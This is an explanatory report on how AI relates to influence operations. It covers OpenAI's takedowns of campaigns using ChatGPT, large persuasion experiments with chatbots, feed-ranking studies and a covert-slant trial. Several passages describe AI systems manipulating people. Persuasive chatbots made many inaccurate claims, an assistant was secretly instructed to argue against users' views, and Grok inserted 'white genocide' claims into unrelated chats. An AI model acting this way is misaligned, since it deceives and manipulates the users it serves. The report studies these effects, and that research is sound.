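AI companies can see inside some influence campaigns because the operators use their products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describe several campaigns whose operators the company banned from ChatGPT. OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 campaigns stay on one platform, category 3 campaigns reach several communities on several platforms, and category 4 campaigns get into the mainstream media.

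| Campaign | Audience that OpenAI could observe | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from China about American tariffs and technology | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
| Posts for Rybar, a pro-Russian network | From 57 to more than 150,000 views for posts written in one batch | Top of 3 |
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Single-digit engagement with typical Facebook posts, but some articles on Argentinian news sites | Low 4 |
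| Articles praising Russia and criticising the West in Africa | About 3,000 followers for one Facebook page and almost none for three others, but articles on African news sites | Low 4 |

The two campaigns with the highest ratings did poorly on social media. They were rated highly because ordinary news sites carried their articles, which gave the operators access to those sites' existing readers. In the African case, many of the articles appeared under the name of an academic who does not seem to exist.

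The Rybar posts are a small natural experiment. A user asked ChatGPT for seven short posts in a single request, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The most viewed came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least viewed came from one with 827. AI made the posts easier to write, but OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six posts are weak evidence, but the retweet forecasts of Martin and colleagues also depended mostly on the poster's record.

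### The campaigns nobody caught

Exposed campaigns may not be typical. Suppose ten of 100 campaigns work. If investigators catch half of the 90 failures but only one of the ten successes, about 2% of the 46 exposed campaigns will have worked, although the true figure is 10%. The bias could also run the other way, because a campaign that reaches millions of people attracts more investigators. If they catch nine of the ten successes and half of the failures, about 17% of the exposed campaigns will have worked.

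OpenAI's own evidence suggests that AI companies don't see much of the activity behind influence campaigns. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports from the same user pointed to hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on the operators' own computers, where no foreign company can monitor their use.

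The posts OpenAI found about Takaichi had almost no audience. The YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most viewed image on the art site Pixiv had 108. But the user reported that platforms had removed nearly 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, and OpenAI calls its evidence "likely incomplete". OpenAI also has an interest in showing that people who abuse its products achieve little, though it rated two of the campaigns as having reached mainstream media.

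Views are also the wrong measure for some of this work. The same user described efforts to silence individual critics, including false complaints meant to get their accounts restricted. In one strictly preemptive effort, operators made fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents, with the stated aim of joining before the dissidents did. OpenAI found batches of accounts that fit the description. The operators had to guess where critics might go next, but they didn't need to forecast which idea would spread.

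### Persuasion in conversation

AI has made a clearer difference to one-to-one persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, the largest so far. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage scale, talked to one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average, and then rated them again. Those whose chatbot had tried to persuade them were compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

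The chatbots moved opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition. Talking with a model was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that a model had written. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect remained.

The researchers then varied the chatbots to learn what made them more persuasive.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving it information about the person | 0.4 |
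| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models only) | 2.3 |

Choosing among drafts raised a fairly small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. Persuasive chatbots are therefore not limited to powerful actors.

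The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained much of the difference in persuasion between conditions, and accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. In the most persuasive combination, the chatbot moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The inaccuracy seems to have been a side effect of making more claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

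*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the AI by 12.9. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

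American voters seem harder to move on candidates. In a 2025 *Nature* study by Hause Lin and others, Trump supporters who talked to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved just over two towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that about a third of the initial shift remained weeks later. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to real campaigns, according to Nature Asia (2025).

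### Why persuading people does not make an idea spread

The people in these experiments had agreed to talk, but a campaign would first have to find people willing to discuss politics with its chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates what this would cost. Ordinary campaigning costs about $100 per vote, assuming it reaches people at five cents each and wins one vote for every 2,000 of them. If a chatbot worked as well as it does in surveys, it would win about one vote in 20 conversations. Each conversation would cost $2.64 to $3.68, or $53 to $74 per vote. Running the model accounts for about five cents of the cost per conversation, and nearly all the rest pays for advertising to find a willing person.

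At that rate, 100,000 votes would take two million conversations. The number of conversations rises in proportion to the votes because this estimate counts only the people the chatbot persuades directly. The experiments measured what participants thought or gave, not whether they repeated the argument to anyone, and people can be persuaded by an idea without passing it on. If each person persuaded then persuaded 0.1 others on average (an R of 0.1), this further persuasion would add only 11% to the campaign's total. With an R of 0.9, it would multiply the total by ten.

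Conversation is more predictable than a campaign that hopes to go viral. Thousands of separate conversations do not influence each other, so luck averages out and a campaign that uses them can predict their total effect quite well. It can influence people without predicting which ideas will spread, but only the people it can reach.

### Changing what people see

A platform can easily reach people because its users look at what the feed shows them. To test how much this matters, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to seven weeks of either the algorithmic feed, which selects and orders posts, or the chronological one in the summer of 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

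Among participants who had used the chronological feed before the experiment, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have Republican policy priorities, such as immigration and crime, than those who did not. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. The overall shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change.

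Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had promoted conservative content, and people who started following conservative activists because of it kept following them after it was turned off. This may explain why earlier experiments that turned off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. The result for turning it on comes from only 1,206 people. They had been using the chronological feed even though the algorithmic feed was the default, so they may differ from most users. The experiment also does not show that anybody at X intended the shift.

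Outside researchers have used AI to re-rank social media feeds themselves. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) gave 1,256 volunteers a browser extension that sent their X feeds to a language model, which identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. After a week, the first group felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than its control group, and the second felt 2.5 degrees colder than its own. Most participants (74%) noticed no change in their experience of the site.

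*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative feed rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 presidential election. On average, the rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The study changed the rankings through a browser extension that worked only on desktop computers, and the researchers expect that platforms could achieve more by changing the ranking for everybody.

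The first group in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, but its feelings moved by only about two degrees. Controlling what people see therefore gives much less control over what they believe, at least over a week. It affects spread more directly, since people can't share a post they never see. These experiments didn't try to promote or bury a particular idea, so they give little evidence of how far a platform could push one.

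### Slanted answers from AI assistants

AI assistants are a newer channel, and their makers can shape every answer. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed at once. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler slant, which might escape notice, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

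Researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, running on DeepSeek and Claude models, and recruited registered voters in three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups. For one group, the assistant was instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fit naturally into a conversation. The other groups used the same assistant without that instruction. At the end, some people in those groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

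Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted answers by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion by 1 point, with a margin of error that includes zero.

After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the covert argument, although the researchers had chosen a topic that fits conversations about work and money. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40% had still never encountered the argument. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it was about 0.057 standard deviations for each of them, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

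That comparison overstates the advantage of the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. If the effect faded as those in the British experiments did, about 0.13 to 0.15 would remain after a month, roughly four times the covert effect.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much influence, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. This conclusion is convincing for subjects that users rarely raise. Another of their tests shows what happens when a subject does come up. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slant could therefore matter more on questions that many people ask an assistant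 in the same month, such as whom to vote for.

### What insiders know

Academic forecasters work with a small part of the evidence. Gauthier and colleagues needed volunteers to install a browser extension to see what X was showing them, and only 784 ran it before the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues could not draw on all of X's posts, so they filled the feeds of one group with posts from other participants' feeds. A platform has all the posts, and records of who saw a post and did nothing. At Facebook, Haimovich and colleagues used 1,889 facts about each post and its page.

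A platform can also run its own experiments. Suppose it shows a new post to 1,000 randomly chosen users. If 1% of viewers share it and each share reaches 90 more people, R is 0.9. The platform would expect ten shares but could easily get seven or 13 by chance, so its estimate of R would range from about 0.6 to 1.2, which is almost useless. If it showed the post to 100,000 users, it would expect 1,000 shares, give or take about 32. Its estimate of R would then be between 0.87 and 0.93, so each initial share would lead to an average of 8 to 14 shares, including itself.

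This forecast relies on early spread that the platform creates itself. On a site with 100 million users, 99.9% would not yet have seen the post. Outsiders cannot do this as cleanly because they cannot choose at random who sees a post. The limit that Martin and colleagues described still applies, since small errors in R cause large errors in predicted reach, and later events can change how people respond.

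Companies that make AI assistants know what people ask in private. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (2025) describes a test that gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, through its memory and custom instructions, and then asked it eight unrelated questions. The answers differed according to the politics ChatGPT had inferred. Knowing more about people may do little for persuasion. Personal information added less than half a point in the British experiments, though those chatbots had only a few facts about each person. It could be more useful for spotting a worry that thousands of people mention to an assistant before anyone posts about it. Researchers outside the companies cannot test this without access to the conversations.

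### Governments at home and abroad

A government's control over the spread of ideas depends on whose platform it is using. The Chinese state can have banned content filtered within seconds at home, but it is an outsider on foreign platforms. In a June report, OpenAI traced one campaign about American data centres to what was probably a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The campaign posted about rising electricity prices, a real public concern, but OpenAI found no sign that it spread beyond the campaign's own accounts.

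Governments can also try to influence what assistants say. President Trump issued an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and the US government planned to require its AI suppliers to measure political bias. These conditions apply to sales to the government, but a company might find it cheaper to change its product for everyone. The way the Pravda network's sites are built suggests that it seeks to influence assistants from outside, but does not show how much any model's answers have changed.

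### Exposure, rivals and distrust

Exposure limits outsiders most, because their accounts break platform rules and companies can remove them, as they did with the accounts attacking Takaichi. Schroeder and colleagues warn that some operators may welcome exposure, because learning that many accounts are fake makes people doubt the real ones. That would help an actor who wants confusion, but not one who wants people to believe a particular claim.

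A platform that changes its ranking breaks none of its own rules, and its users may never notice the change or leave because of it. People whom Gauthier and colleagues moved to X's algorithmic feed used the site more than those who stayed on the chronological one. Leaks, audits and experiments by outsiders can still expose a slant, but that takes time. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023 and published the results in *Nature* in 2026.

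Rival campaigns can cancel each other out. Each participant in the chatbot experiments heard only one side. If a voter talked to an AI on one side of an issue and an elite debater on the other, and the effects simply subtracted, the net shift would be 12.9 − 8.3 = 4.6 points. With equally good chatbots on both sides, it would be zero. The success of a small open model suggests that many campaigns could afford a good chatbot. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that honest campaigns could match malicious ones, because outrage spreads further than careful argument and honest campaigners will not impersonate people. This objection is weaker when both sides are willing to deceive. Competition is weakest inside a single feed, where the platform decides how much of each side a user sees.

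Distrust also reduces persuasion but does not eliminate it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party. The strongest version cut the persuasive effect by 28%: 22% of those who read it abandoned the misconception, compared with 34% of those who read no message. People who read this version also wrote more and argued harder. The study warned them just before the conversation, whereas few people would be warned about a chatbot that was covertly slanted.

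Schroeder and colleagues expect that when AI-written posts flood a feed, users and ranking systems will rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. General distrust would therefore make it harder for new accounts, including those in an outsider's swarm, to get noticed, while celebrities, politicians and large brands would gain attention.
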